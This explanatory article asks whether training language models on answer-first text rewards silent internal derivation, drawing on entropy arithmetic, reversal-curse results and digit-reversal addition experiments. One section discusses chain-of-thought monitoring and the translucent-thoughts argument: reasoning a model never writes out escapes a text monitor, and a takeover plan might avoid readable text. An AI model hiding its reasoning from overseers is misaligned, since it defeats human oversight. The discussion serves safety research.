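# Predicting conclusions that come before their justifications: answer-first text and silent derivation in language models

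## Conclusion-first texts and the argument that they reward hidden reasoning

Conclusion-first text gives a result before the reasoning or evidence that supports it. A scientific abstract states the finding before the methods section explains how researchers obtained it, and the key at the back of a textbook gives answers with no working. Developers train language models to predict text in the order it appears on the page, so when the result comes first, the model has to predict it before any of the reasons have appeared. One way to do that well is silent derivation, which means working out the result inside the network without writing down any intermediate steps. People who work on AI safety have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether real text pushes models towards silent derivation and how well models can do it.

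### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits, or punctuation marks. It uses all the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to the actual next token throughout an enormous body of text.

The penalty at each token, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when the probability is 1/2, 2 bits when it is 1/4, and about 10 bits when it is 1/1000. After each batch of text, gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The loss depends only on the probability given to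 the true token, not on how the network computed it.

People are not very good at next-token prediction. In August 2022, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence had people play a guessing game on internet text, and language models seemed to be much better at the task (*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*). So predicting human writing is a different skill from producing it.

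A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input text to the probabilities for the next token. The text goes through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard arithmetic problem.

*How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (2026), an essay by Andresen, explains chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer, using the example of multiplying 8,734 by 6,892. Few people can do this in their heads, but most adults can do it with a pencil, because the partial products (52,404,000, 6,987,200, 786,060 and 17,468) stay on the paper until they are added up to 60,194,728. A model's written steps serve the same purpose, because each one becomes part of the text that the next forward pass takes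 in. According to Andresen, anonymous posters on the message board 4chan described the technique in late 2020: they told GPT-3 to show its work, and it solved maths problems that it had failed moments before. Labs now train all the most capable models to reason this way by default. An immediate answer is one with no written steps before it.

### Why results come first

People who write conclusion-first texts nearly always worked out their reasons before they reached the conclusion. Why those reasons don't appear before the conclusion varies between texts.

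Authors often do their reasoning off the page. Someone writing an answer key solves "3x + 7 = 22" on scrap paper or in their head, then prints only "x = 5". Similarly, a theorem such as "There are infinitely many prime numbers" is stated above its proof, although nobody could have been sure of it without having the proof, or most of one.

In other texts, the author wrote the summary last and then moved it to the top. An abstract might contain the sentence "Patients on the new drug left hospital two days earlier" ten pages before the tables that support it. Similarly, a court judgment may open with its holding, the ruling on the legal point at issue, such as "We hold that the search was unlawful."

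Journalists put the outcome first because it is the news. Most readers learn all they want to know from a headline like "Council rejects stadium plan, 7–4". The story then gives the facts in descending order of importance, a structure reporters call the inverted pyramid, so that a reader can stop at any point. The reasons for the outcome are placed by their news value too, so they may come in the last paragraph or be left out.

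Conclusion-first texts differ in how much information they give a predictor before the result. A worksheet states the whole problem first, and the problem determines the answer. An abstract usually has a sentence or two about the question and method before the finding, which narrows the possibilities without settling them. Almost nothing precedes a headline, so a predictor could not work out a 7–4 vote by reasoning. Silent derivation can help only where the earlier text, together with what the model has learned about the world, makes one result more likely than others.

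### The argument

The case for thinking that conclusion-first text rewards silent derivation goes like this:

1. Training scores the model on every token, including the tokens that state the result.
2. In conclusion-first text the reasoning is absent from everything the model has taken in up to that point, so the model cannot simply follow it to its end.
3. Where the result follows from the earlier text, a network that derives it will give it a higher probability than a network that guesses, and so will have a lower loss.
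4. Training moves the parameters towards whatever lowers the loss, and therefore towards deriving the result internally.

Suppose a multiple-choice maths test has four options per question, and the correct letter appears immediately after each question. A model that cannot tell which answer is right gives each letter a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits per answer. Another model works the problems out and is right 97 times in 100. It puts 97% on its chosen letter and 1% on each of the others. Its loss is about 0.04 bits when it is right and 6.6 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.24 bits. Working out the answers therefore lowers the loss by about 1.76 bits per question.

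In April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), made a broad version of the argument, claiming that prediction is harder than imitation. He was responding to the common reassurance that models trained only to imitate human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Someone making up nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, he argued, but a predictor has to put high probability on the particular nonsense that comes next. It also has to foresee which slips people will make in conversation. The model gets only one forward pass per token, even for text that took hours or days to write. His examples of text that could demand more of the predictor than of the writer included the results sections of scientific papers, news stories, and a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors.

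Only some of these examples involve conclusion-first text. The nonsense words and the slips are hard to predict because the predictor would need to know a stranger's mind, and there is no derivation to reconstruct. The papers and the list of products are more relevant, since somebody or something did work that the earlier text leaves out. Yudkowsky's argument does establish that the task has no ceiling at human level. A model that predicted all internet text as well as possible would have to be better than people at many things. Yudkowsky did not claim that GPT-4, then the newest model, was close to that, and the argument does not establish how close training will bring a real network.

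The narrower point about answers appears in a comment on Fabien Roger's LessWrong post *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight* (GreaterWrong, 2022). Roger had compared a single forward pass to human intuition and chain of thought to slow, deliberate thinking. The post argued that a model trained only on next-token prediction would do its difficult thinking in the text it wrote, where people could read it. The commenter objected that human text is full of the results of thinking as well as the thoughts. An answer sheet for a multiple-choice maths test, for example, "does not contain the cognition used to generate the answers". The commenter asked whether this shouldn't give models an incentive to do more and more of what humans do deliberately within a single forward pass.

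### Two replies

Roger granted this in principle, since a "Dyson Sphere GPT", a model powered by something like the energy of a whole star, would be far beyond humans at everything without writing a single step. But Roger thought the models anyone is likely to build would be held back because a forward pass allows only a limited number of serial steps, computations that each have to wait for the one before. Human intuition uses a number of serial steps of the same order of magnitude, so Roger expected whatever is hard for human intuition to stay hard for a model's immediate answers. Roger predicted that people answering multiple-choice maths questions on instinct, just after hearing them read aloud at double speed, would beat models that answer immediately until roughly the arrival of AGI, by which Roger means AI that can automate all cognitive tasks.

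The incentive the commenter describes remains, because Roger's point is about how much a network can do in response to it. A limit on serial steps caps the length of a silent derivation but still allows short ones. A word problem that takes two additions may fit within the limit, while a long proof does not. They therefore disagree about degree, and measurements of immediate answers can test Roger's forecast.

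A critic replying to Yudkowsky challenged the incentive itself, agreeing that the prediction task is unlimited in difficulty but denying that this shows much about what a given model will learn. The critic argued that brains and networks both have limited resources, and reduce their prediction error best by using them where they improve predictions most. To guess the next word in a list of random words, a mind would have to model the speaker in extreme detail for a tiny gain. The simplest way to predict a systematic human error is often to run through the same faulty process that produced it, whereas predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers. The critic also pointed out that a reward for success doesn't create the ability to succeed.

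In the multiple-choice test, the saving of 1.76 bits is large for one token. But if each question and its options take up a hundred tokens, the saving is less than 0.02 bits per token of test paper. If test papers also make up one part in ten thousand of the training text, the saving is about two millionths of a bit per token overall. A network of limited size might do better to use its parameters on more common patterns.

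However, a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, runs every layer at every token. Another commenter under Roger's post observed that most tokens are easy, so much of this computation is wasted. Deriving a result before predicting it can therefore use computation that the model would run anyway. The tighter limits are the model's parameter capacity and the number of training examples from which it can learn the skill. A skill that helps in many contexts, such as small arithmetic or keeping track of dates, probably improves predictions enough to be worth learning, but one that helps only with lists of factored products probably doesn't, at least at the frequency with which such lists occur.

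The same commenter noticed that GPT-3 usually answered hard multi-step questions immediately, because in ordinary text the answer usually comes right after the question and only a small niche of text spells out the steps in between. Many of those answers were wrong. Conclusion-first text therefore has the side effect of teaching a model to answer immediately, even on questions it has not taught the model to answer correctly.

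### Four ways to predict a result

A model can give high probability to a correct result without having derived it. For example, a model predicting what follows the equals sign in "37 × 24 = 888" could give high probability to 888 without having done the multiplication.

The model may recall the answer without deriving it. If the line, or the same fact in other words, appeared often enough in the training text, the parameters can store it.

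A language model may guess an answer from surface cues, which are features of the text that tend to accompany certain answers but have nothing to do with why they are right. For example, products on school worksheets are mostly short numbers, and in some collection of tests C may be the correct choice more often than A. Machine-learning researchers have repeatedly found models that do well on a benchmark and keep much of their score when the part of the input that contains the problem is deleted.

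A network may use a learned shortcut, a procedure that operates on the given numbers without completing the calculation. For 37 × 24, rounding to 40 × 20 gives 800, which suggests that the first digit is 8. Multiplying the last digits, 7 × 4 = 28, shows that the last digit is also 8. With these two shortcuts, the network would have the first and last digits of 888 but would still have to guess the middle one. On some other problems, rounding would give the wrong first digit as well.

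The model may instead derive the answer to 37 × 24 by computing something equivalent to 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148 and adding the two. These internal steps needn't resemble the ones a person would write down. In a related discussion, a commenter distinguished the reasoning a model learns by emulating people who show their work from the reasoning it develops by predicting their results in any way that works. The second kind has no particular reason to resemble human reasoning, although the commenter suspected that it might turn out much the same.

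No sharp line separates shortcuts from derivations. Long multiplication, for example, is itself a shortcut for repeated addition. It is reasonable to call a procedure a derivation if it gives the right answer to all problems of a given kind that fit in the network, and a shortcut if it works only on a convenient subset.

Whether a model predicts an answer by recall, cues, shortcuts or derivation, the same probability gives the same loss. This weakens the argument that conclusion-first texts reward hidden reasoning, because training leads to derivation only where the other methods leave much of the loss in place and the model can learn to derive the answer. On a widely copied worksheet of small products, recall may be enough. A low loss on answer keys is therefore poor evidence of silent derivation.

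*Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay disputing the view that language models only perform clever parlour tricks, similarly distinguishes between rote memorisation, shallow patterns and general algorithms. It accepts that memorisation or shallow patterns are often the right description. To show that they aren't always, it cites evidence that small transformers trained on binary addition, and on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), learned fully general algorithms. Training can therefore produce a real algorithm inside a network. But those networks were trained only on sums, so it doesn't follow that a model trained on the whole internet, where sums are a small part of the text, will do the same.

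Testing a model on new material helps separate recall from derivation. Lehr et al. (2024) tested ChatGPT on several tasks from the scientific process and found that it could simulate known results but had little success at predicting highly novel data. This does not establish that the model was remembering rather than reasoning, because it may be impossible for any reader to derive the outcome of a new experiment from its description. The ChatGPT of 2024 is also far behind current models. A better test uses new problems whose answers are completely determined by the text, such as sums with randomly chosen digits. Recall is useless if the numbers are long enough, and surface cues reveal little more than the length of the answer.

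### Inner search and goals

Some people who study AI risk ask whether training a network on next-token prediction, which looks harmless, could lead it to search through options internally or have goals of its own. Silent derivation is relevant because it is reasoning that nobody can read. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), a group that includes members from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describe AI systems that "think" in human language as a unique opportunity for safety because their thinking can be monitored. A monitor that reads text will miss any reasoning the model doesn't write out.

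*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger's follow-up to the 2022 post, builds a broader argument on the same idea. It supposes that the first AGIs will have language models at their core, that no single forward pass will be enough to find an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that the models will handle complex tasks by writing English. Roger put the probability that all three are true at around 20%, conditional on AGI arriving before 2030. If they are, a dangerous plan has to pass through text at some stage, which gives overseers a chance to stop it. This is less reassuring the more a model can derive silently. One way Roger said the hypotheses could be wrong is that a few thousand serial steps might be enough for advanced planning.

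A system can derive an answer without having a goal, as a pocket calculator does. *Janus Simulators*, a blog essay that looks back at the early years of AI alignment, distinguishes an agent, which has a built-in goal such as stopping global warming and pursues it without further human intervention, from an oracle, which answers questions. A network might even search without being an agent. To predict the solution printed under a maze, it could try several paths internally and drop the dead ends, and the search would end once it produced the answer. A goal would have to persist from one text to the next and steer what the model does, even toward a wrong answer if that served the goal. Training on answer keys doesn't encourage this, since wrong answers raise the loss. The argument from conclusion-first text does not settle whether machinery for internal search, once developed through prediction,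 could later serve a goal that came from some other kind of training.

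## Why order changes the computation but not the total information

Putting a conclusion before its justification does not change how much information the two contain together. The usual measure of that information is entropy, written H. It is the average loss, in bits, of a perfect predictor, one that gives every continuation exactly the probability it really has. Call the conclusion C and the justification J. H(J given C) is then the perfect predictor's average loss on the justification once the conclusion has appeared. The chain rule of probability gives

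H(C) + H(J given C) = H(J) + H(C given J)

Both sides equal the entropy of the pair. The probability of seeing both C and J is a product of two probabilities no matter which comes first, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written as 3 × 4 = 12. From left to right, each factor carries 3.2 bits because nine digits are equally likely, and the product adds none because the factors determine it. From right to left, the final 2 carries about 2.8 bits because 12 of the 81 products end in 2. The 1 adds 1.6 bits because 4 of those 12 products equal 12. The 4 adds 2 bits because 12 could be 2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 or 4 × 3, and the 3 is then certain. The total is about 6.3 bits in either direction. *Probability Consistency in Large Language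 Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total is the same for any fixed order of the tokens, even a scrambled one.

When a justification J fully determines its conclusion C, H(C given J) is zero, so H(C) + H(J given C) equals H(J). If the conclusion comes first, a perfect predictor has an average loss of H(C) bits on the conclusion, and its average loss on the justification is lower by the same amount. For example, someone who has read that a court held a search unlawful will be less surprised to then learn that the officers had no warrant.

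A real model's average loss is the entropy plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. The order of the text can't change the entropy, but it can change the penalty, because the network may be able to do the calculation that one order requires but not the other.

### Multiplying and factoring

Yudkowsky's list of products, each followed by its two prime factors, is an extreme case. To predict the second number in a line such as "10403, 101, 103", a model has to factor 10,403. If the factors come first, as in "101, 103, 10403", it only has to multiply them to predict the product. Both lists contain the same information, because the factors determine the product and the product determines the factors (in ascending order).

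Papadopoulos and colleagues tested almost the same case. They generated 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000 and wrote each pair followed by its product. They then trained one transformer on the lines in forward order and an identical one on the lines in reverse. The table gives their results, converted to bits.

| Order | Part of the line | Perfect predictor | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
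| Factors first | Smaller prime | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| | Larger prime | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| | Product | 0 | 6.6 |
| | Total | 25.5 | 32.0 |
| Product first | Product | 25.5 | 31.1 |
| | Larger prime | 0 | 12.1 |
| | Smaller prime | 0 | 0.03 |
| | Total | 25.5 | 43.3 |

The factors-first model predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply them, though imperfectly. The product-first model got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, which requires only division. Its loss on the product was also more than 5 bits above the minimum, because it had not learned which numbers of up to ten digits are products of two such primes.

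An ordinary computer can factor numbers this small in a moment. For a ten-digit number, it only has to try the 9,592 primes below 100,000. The network had to produce the first digit of the factor after a fixed number of layers. The seven-token separator between the product and the factors gave it extra positions to compute in, but not enough. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish between calculations that a network can't represent with any parameters and those that it could represent but doesn't learn. They expect larger models to learn multiplication eventually, and factoring to remain out of reach as the numbers grow.

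Dedicated software can factor much larger numbers. On September 19, 2026, Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, into two 135-digit primes, which are listed in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). This 896-bit number was still the record on December 1, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such results. The site estimates that a 1024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, and a 2048-bit number, the standard size for RSA encryption keys, about 35 billion times as much. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit keys in November, but that keys of 2048 bits and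 above remain secure.

Multiplying two 135-digit primes takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Suppose a web page listed 2048-bit products followed by their factors. A model that couldn't factor them would incur a loss of roughly 1,000 bits on every line, far more than on a long paragraph of English. Learning to factor would greatly reduce that loss, but no amount of training on the page would be likely to produce a network that could do it.

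### What one answer is worth

Deriving the answer reduces the loss much less in ordinary text. Suppose a document answers a yes-or-no question in its first word and then explains the answer in 300 tokens. Assume that the question determines the answer, that yes and no are equally common, and that the explanation has a loss of 1.5 bits per token. A model that guesses has a loss of 1 bit on the answer, while a model that derives it has a loss of zero. Both have a loss of about 450 bits on the explanation, so derivation reduces the total from about 451 bits to 450, or by about 0.2%.

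The relative reduction depends on the figure of 1.5 bits. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a 405-million-parameter English model on web text, and its final loss was about 4.2 bits per token. At that rate, the explanation would contribute about 1,250 bits, and the reduction would be less than 0.1%. Larger models predict text better, so the answer makes up a larger share of their remaining loss.

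The type of answer matters more. The following table keeps the 450-bit explanation and changes only what comes before it.

| Answer | Loss from guessing (bits) | Share of the document's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, where 90% of answers are yes | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Yes or no, equally common | 1 | 0.2% |
| One of four options, equally common | 2 | 0.4% |
| A four-digit number, all equally likely | 13.1 | 2.8% |
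| A 20-digit number, all equally likely | 66.3 | 12.8% |

Numbers are hard to guess because each unpredictable digit adds 3.3 bits of uncertainty. For a four-digit product, the shortcuts for the first and last digits would remove about half of the 13.1 bits.

A long answer can carry little more information than a yes or no. In "The landlord wins, because the tenant never gave written notice", the word "landlord" resolves most of the uncertainty about the outcome. During training, the model is given the correct earlier words when it predicts each later one, even if it gave them a low probability, so a wrong prediction about the winner adds to the loss only once. The reason after the comma carries more information, but it is already part of the justification.

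If such documents make up a thousandth of the training text, the saving falls to about two millionths of the total loss, but a training set of ten trillion tokens would still contain more than 30 million such documents. That many questions about which of two dates is earlier would give a network plenty of practice at one skill, but the same number on unrelated points of law, medicine and engineering might give it only a few examples of each kind of reasoning.

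The estimate leaves out one possible benefit. A model that has derived the answer may also predict the explanation better, since the explanation probably uses some of the same intermediate results. If this reduced the bits needed for the explanation by 1%, it would save 4.5 bits, more than four times the saving on the answer. But the model may get much of that benefit without deriving the answer early, because it can work out each step when it gets there, with the answer and the previous steps in its context.

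If the explanation came first, a model unable to derive the answer at the outset might still incur the same one bit of loss, spread over the points where the argument turns towards yes or no. However, each turn may follow from the text just before it by a step short enough to compute in one forward pass. Explanation-first text can therefore give a limited network a lower total loss, although the entropy is the same.

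### The calibrated guess

A model that doesn't derive the answer can still do better than chance by making a calibrated guess, in which it assigns each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is correct in similar contexts. Training encourages this directly because the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor minimises its expected loss by giving the probabilities it has grounds for.

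Suppose a model can predict the answer correctly 80% of the time from the wording of the question. If it gives that answer a probability of 80%, its average loss is 0.72 bits. Perfect derivation would then save 0.72 bits, rather than the full bit in the example above.

Calibration also makes it harder for a half-learned derivation to improve predictions. If an internal calculation is right 80% of the time, and simpler cues are too, the calculation helps only if its mistakes fall on different questions. If the network gave the calculation's result a probability of 99%, its average loss would be 1.34 bits, more than the 1 bit it would lose by giving each of two possible answers 50%. Gradient descent improves a network by small adjustments, so it is hard for a network that already guesses well to learn a derivation that becomes useful only when nearly complete. A derivation is much easier to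 learn if it improves predictions a little at each stage, perhaps by getting the easy cases right first.

### Training on text in both directions

Reversing a whole body of text can test how much order matters in ordinary language. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared the two directions in 1951 by having people guess the next or the previous letter. People seemed to find guessing backward much harder, but they scored only slightly worse.

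Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks. They trained pairs of identical models on the same web text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. For the 405-million-parameter models, the loss was 0.76% higher backward in English and 2.65% higher in French. They found the gap in all the languages they tested, including Finnish, Vietnamese and Turkish, and in older types of network. The gap grew with model size and with the amount of context the models could use. For the smallest English model, with 4.9 million parameters, the loss was 0.33% lower backward.

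"Arrows of Time for Large Language Models" explains the gap between forward and backward prediction by analogy with factoring. Some operations are simple in one direction and complicated in the other, even if no information is lost. To demonstrate this, the researchers used strings of bits in which each bit of the second half depends on only a few bits of the first. Recovering the first half from the second usually involves combining many more bits. They trained models on these strings until the models had learned the rule perfectly, then made small changes to the forward rule. The forward models adapted faster. The researchers suggest that human languages might have developed a similar bias because people pass on language by speaking and listening in the forward direction, but their experiments don't test this.

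Luo and colleagues criticised earlier comparisons, including the one by Papadopoulos and colleagues, for details that break the mathematical equivalence. Some studies left out the special token that marks the start of a text, so the forward model was never scored on the first word or the backward model on the last. Others split text into tokens differently in the two directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues did this only as a side check and found that it made little difference.

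Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2-style models on 20 years of neuroscience papers, using three random starting points for each combination of three model sizes and three token orders. The orders were forward, backward, and a fixed scramble of the positions in each passage. The same passages were hard for the forward and backward models, with a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models had a slightly lower loss. That advantage again grew with size, from 0.19 standard deviations for the smallest models to 0.67 for the largest. The scrambled models did much worse than either. Luo and colleagues attributed much of this gap to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. In the forward and backward models, attention strongly favoured tokens that were nearby or at the far end of the passage.

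The forward and backward models were about equally good at telling real neuroscience abstracts from versions with altered results. Models with slightly different average losses can still perform about equally well on a particular task.

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the training objective gives a model no incentive to prefer either direction, and that chain of thought and later training can be seen as ways of reintroducing a preferred direction. The first claim is correct for entropy, because the chain rule gives the same total in both directions. But this doesn't mean that real networks learn equally well in both directions, and the measured gaps show that they don't.

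None of these experiments measures the effect of putting conclusions first. Reversing the tokens turns "The search was unlawful because the officers had no warrant" into "warrant no had officers the because unlawful was search The", which puts the reason first but also destroys the grammar. Ordinary text contains both conclusion-first and reason-first passages, and reversal turns each kind into the other. A gap of 1% to 3% averaged over every token could also hide a large effect on the few tokens that state results. Small transformers trained to add give a cleaner comparison, because reversing the digits of the answer changes nothing else.

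### The reversal curse

Order also affects what a model can do with the information after training. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". This matters here because conclusion-first text trains a model to predict reasons from a conclusion, while a person who wants advice usually needs the model to work from reasons to a conclusion.

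Berglund and colleagues used invented people in their main experiment, so that the facts couldn't have been in the models' earlier training data. One statement was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some people the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each set contained 30 facts, each in 30 different wordings. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these statements, which means they trained the existing model further, and then tested whether it could give the description from the name and the name from the description.

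| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The failure also appeared in the probabilities the model assigned to names. Given a description that had always followed the name in training, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same data. Larger models, different training settings and more data did not help. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders, from which a model might have learned that such statements are reversible, did not help either.

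In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. Some instructions put the question first ("Answer this question with that answer"), and others put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). The training data also included 1,000 worked examples of how to apply the instructions. When tested on 100 other questions, the models were over 80% accurate if the instruction had put the question first, but less than 7% accurate if it had put the answer first.

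They also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama-1 models, which were not trained to avoid such questions, showed a similar gap.

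In principle, a model that predicts justifications from conclusions has the information it needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule gives

P(C given J) = P(C) × P(J given C) / P(J)

To infer a yes-or-no conclusion from its justification, one could run the model once after "yes" and once after "no", then compare the probabilities it gives to the justification, adjusting for how common each answer is. If the conclusion is a name, this would mean trying every candidate. Ordinary use of a model does not include this search, and training does not require the network to do it internally. Luo and colleagues point out more generally that a model trained in one order does not explicitly model the probabilities needed for another, and that recovering them by sampling would take too much computation for a large body of text.

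So a model that had seen only verdicts followed by reasons could become good at producing reasons for a given verdict without becoming good at reaching verdicts. But the reversal curse mainly affects the recall of particular facts. By contrast, a network that had learned a general method for addition while predicting answer keys could use the same circuits for sums in other settings. Berglund and colleagues also found that the curse disappears when the statement is in the prompt. A model that reads "A is B" there can infer "B is A". A model that reads reasons in its prompt may therefore be able to draw the conclusion even if its training text usually put the conclusion first.

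The accuracies above belong to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama-1, and are not estimates for 2026 models. A current model that can write before it answers can also work around the problem in a way the 2023 tests did not allow. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list actors of about the right age, recall each one's mother, and stop when the name matched. Each recall would go from actor to mother, the direction the model had learned, and once the matching statement was in its context, the model could easily reverse it. For facts learned in only one direction, the order of the training text should therefore matter most when the model answers immediately, because it cannot write such a list first.

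## Reversed digits in small transformers trained to add

Written addition is a small example of conclusion-first text. In "128+367=495", the first digit of the answer is 4 only because the tens column doesn't carry, and most people would work out the units and tens columns before writing that 4. The two numbers being added determine the whole answer, whichever order its digits are written in. So if a network learns the plain format (495) less well than the reversed format (594), the difference must come from the network.

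### Sums of two numbers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, made this comparison with NanoGPT, a small open-source relative of GPT-2. Their model had 10.6 million parameters in six layers and read each character as a separate token. They trained it from random parameters on sums of two numbers of up to three digits, and tested it on 10,000 sums that were not in the training data. The operands kept their usual order in both formats, and only the order of the answer's digits changed.

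With 10,000 training examples, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85% in the plain format (87.18% in the paper's table) and reached 99.97% in the reverse format. The reverse model improved abruptly, going from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, with the sharpest rise near 2,500.

Recall of training examples can't explain this. When Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the possible operands from the training data, the reverse model still got 100% on sums that contained them. It did worse when a digit never appeared in a particular place during training. A model that had never seen a 5 in the units place got only 66% of the sums with a 5 there.

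Lee and colleagues explain the advantage of the reverse format with two lemmas:

- An algorithm that writes a sum from the leading digit down must have access to every digit of both operands before it writes anything.
- An algorithm that writes the units digit first needs only three inputs at each step: the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one.

In the proof of the first lemma, one operand is 999. If the other is 000, the sum is 999. Changing any one zero to a 1 makes the sum 1099, 1009 or 1000, so each digit of the second operand can change the first digit of the answer. The second lemma describes the addition method children learn at school.

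In the reverse format, the model doesn't have to store the carry, because it can be computed from the digits already in the text. Suppose a column contains 4 and 5. If the digit written for that column is 9, no carry came in and none goes out. If it is 0, a carry came in and another goes out.

Another of their experiments suggests that the reverse model worked column by column. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of the answer with random wrong ones and had the model predict the third. The reverse model was exactly right 81.26% of the time and never off by more than 1, as expected if it added the column correctly but sometimes got the carry wrong. The plain model was right only 49.88% of the time. Its third digit was the units digit, which depends only on the operands' units digits, so it had come to rely on earlier answer digits that it didn't need.

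### How much of the gap is due to order

The comparison has a flaw, shown in the paper's appendix. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign at each end of every reversed example but not the plain ones, because they wanted the baseline to look like conventional data. In a separate test, adding the same delimiter to plain sums raised accuracy from 88.17% to 97.76%. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length helped about as much. So most of the gap of almost 13 percentage points between the formats comes from the delimiter.

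What remains is still substantial. With the delimiter, the plain model got about one sum in 45 wrong, against one in 3,300 for the reverse model, and it needed more examples to get there. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also compares the two orders on three-digit sums, with zero-padding in both, and finds that the reverse format needs less training. (Training without the correct earlier tokens came out in between.)

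The choice of training sums also mattered, but less. Of the million possible pairs of operands below 1,000, only 100 consist of two one-digit numbers, so a random sample almost never includes them. Lee and colleagues therefore used all 100, along with 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, and balanced the set so that sums with zero, one, two and three carries were equally common. In a test with zero-padded numbers, balancing the carries raised overall accuracy only from 97.74% to 98.29%, but raised accuracy on sums with three carries from 94.98% to 98.22%.

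The first lemma describes a worst case, and *Number Cookbook* (2024), a study of how language models handle numbers, argues that it is rare. If the digits in the next column to the right add to 10 or more, that column carries, and if they add to 8 or less, it doesn't, regardless of the columns further right. The model has to look further only when the digits add to exactly 9, which happens in one column out of ten. A sum like 44445 + 55556 = 100001, where a carry runs through every column, is very rare among random sums. A model that checked only the next three columns to the right would get the carry right about 999 times in 1,000.

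*Number Cookbook* tested this view on models with 100 million parameters, trained on numbers of one to eight digits. Reversing the digits, padding with zeros and doing both all beat the plain format by similar amounts. If reversal helped mainly with carries, combining it with padding should have beaten padding alone. The paper concludes that both mostly help the model line up matching digits and help only a little with carries.

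The plain format therefore usually requires very little silent derivation. A short look ahead is enough for most digits, and trained networks do develop circuits that anticipate carries. But Lee and colleagues found that as the operands grew from five to seven to ten digits, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the number needed for the reverse format stayed about the same.

### Writing the steps down

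Lee and colleagues also tried chain of thought in two scratchpad formats. For 128+367, the simplified scratchpad gives the digit and the carry for each column, starting from the units (5 carry 1, 9 carry 0, 4 carry 0), and then the answer, 495. The detailed scratchpad also lists the digits still to add and spells out each calculation. Both formats give the final answer with its leading digit first, but by then the model only has to copy the digits from the steps.

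| Format | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Not reached | 13 |
| Reverse | More than 4,000 | 15 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 |

More detailed formats needed fewer training examples but more text. The detailed scratchpad needed 281,000 tokens of training data and the simplified one 128,000. The reverse format needed the least text of the three because the digits of the answer also record the carries, which provides some of the benefit of a scratchpad without extra text.

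When Lee and colleagues filled the simplified scratchpad with random digits and carries while keeping the final answers correct, the model learned more slowly but still reached full accuracy with enough examples. It had learned to derive the answer without using the written steps.

### Models that have already learned the usual order

Pretrained language models have read a huge number of sums in the plain format before anyone trains them on reversed digits. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples in each format. They warn that reversing the digits can lower the accuracy of such models, but the results depend on the operation.

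| Model | Addition, plain | Addition, reverse | Subtraction, plain | Subtraction, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (largest) | 34% | 80.9% | 84.8% | 66.0% |
| Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 24.1% | 6% |
| Ada (smallest) | 0.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

Reversal helped all three models with addition and hurt all three with subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had to unlearn the usual format, but that should have hurt addition as well. Another difficulty with subtraction is that reversing "-372" gives "273-", which puts the minus sign last even though every digit depends on which operand is larger. That can't be the whole reason either, since small models trained from scratch did better at subtraction in the reverse format, although the delimiter again helped them.

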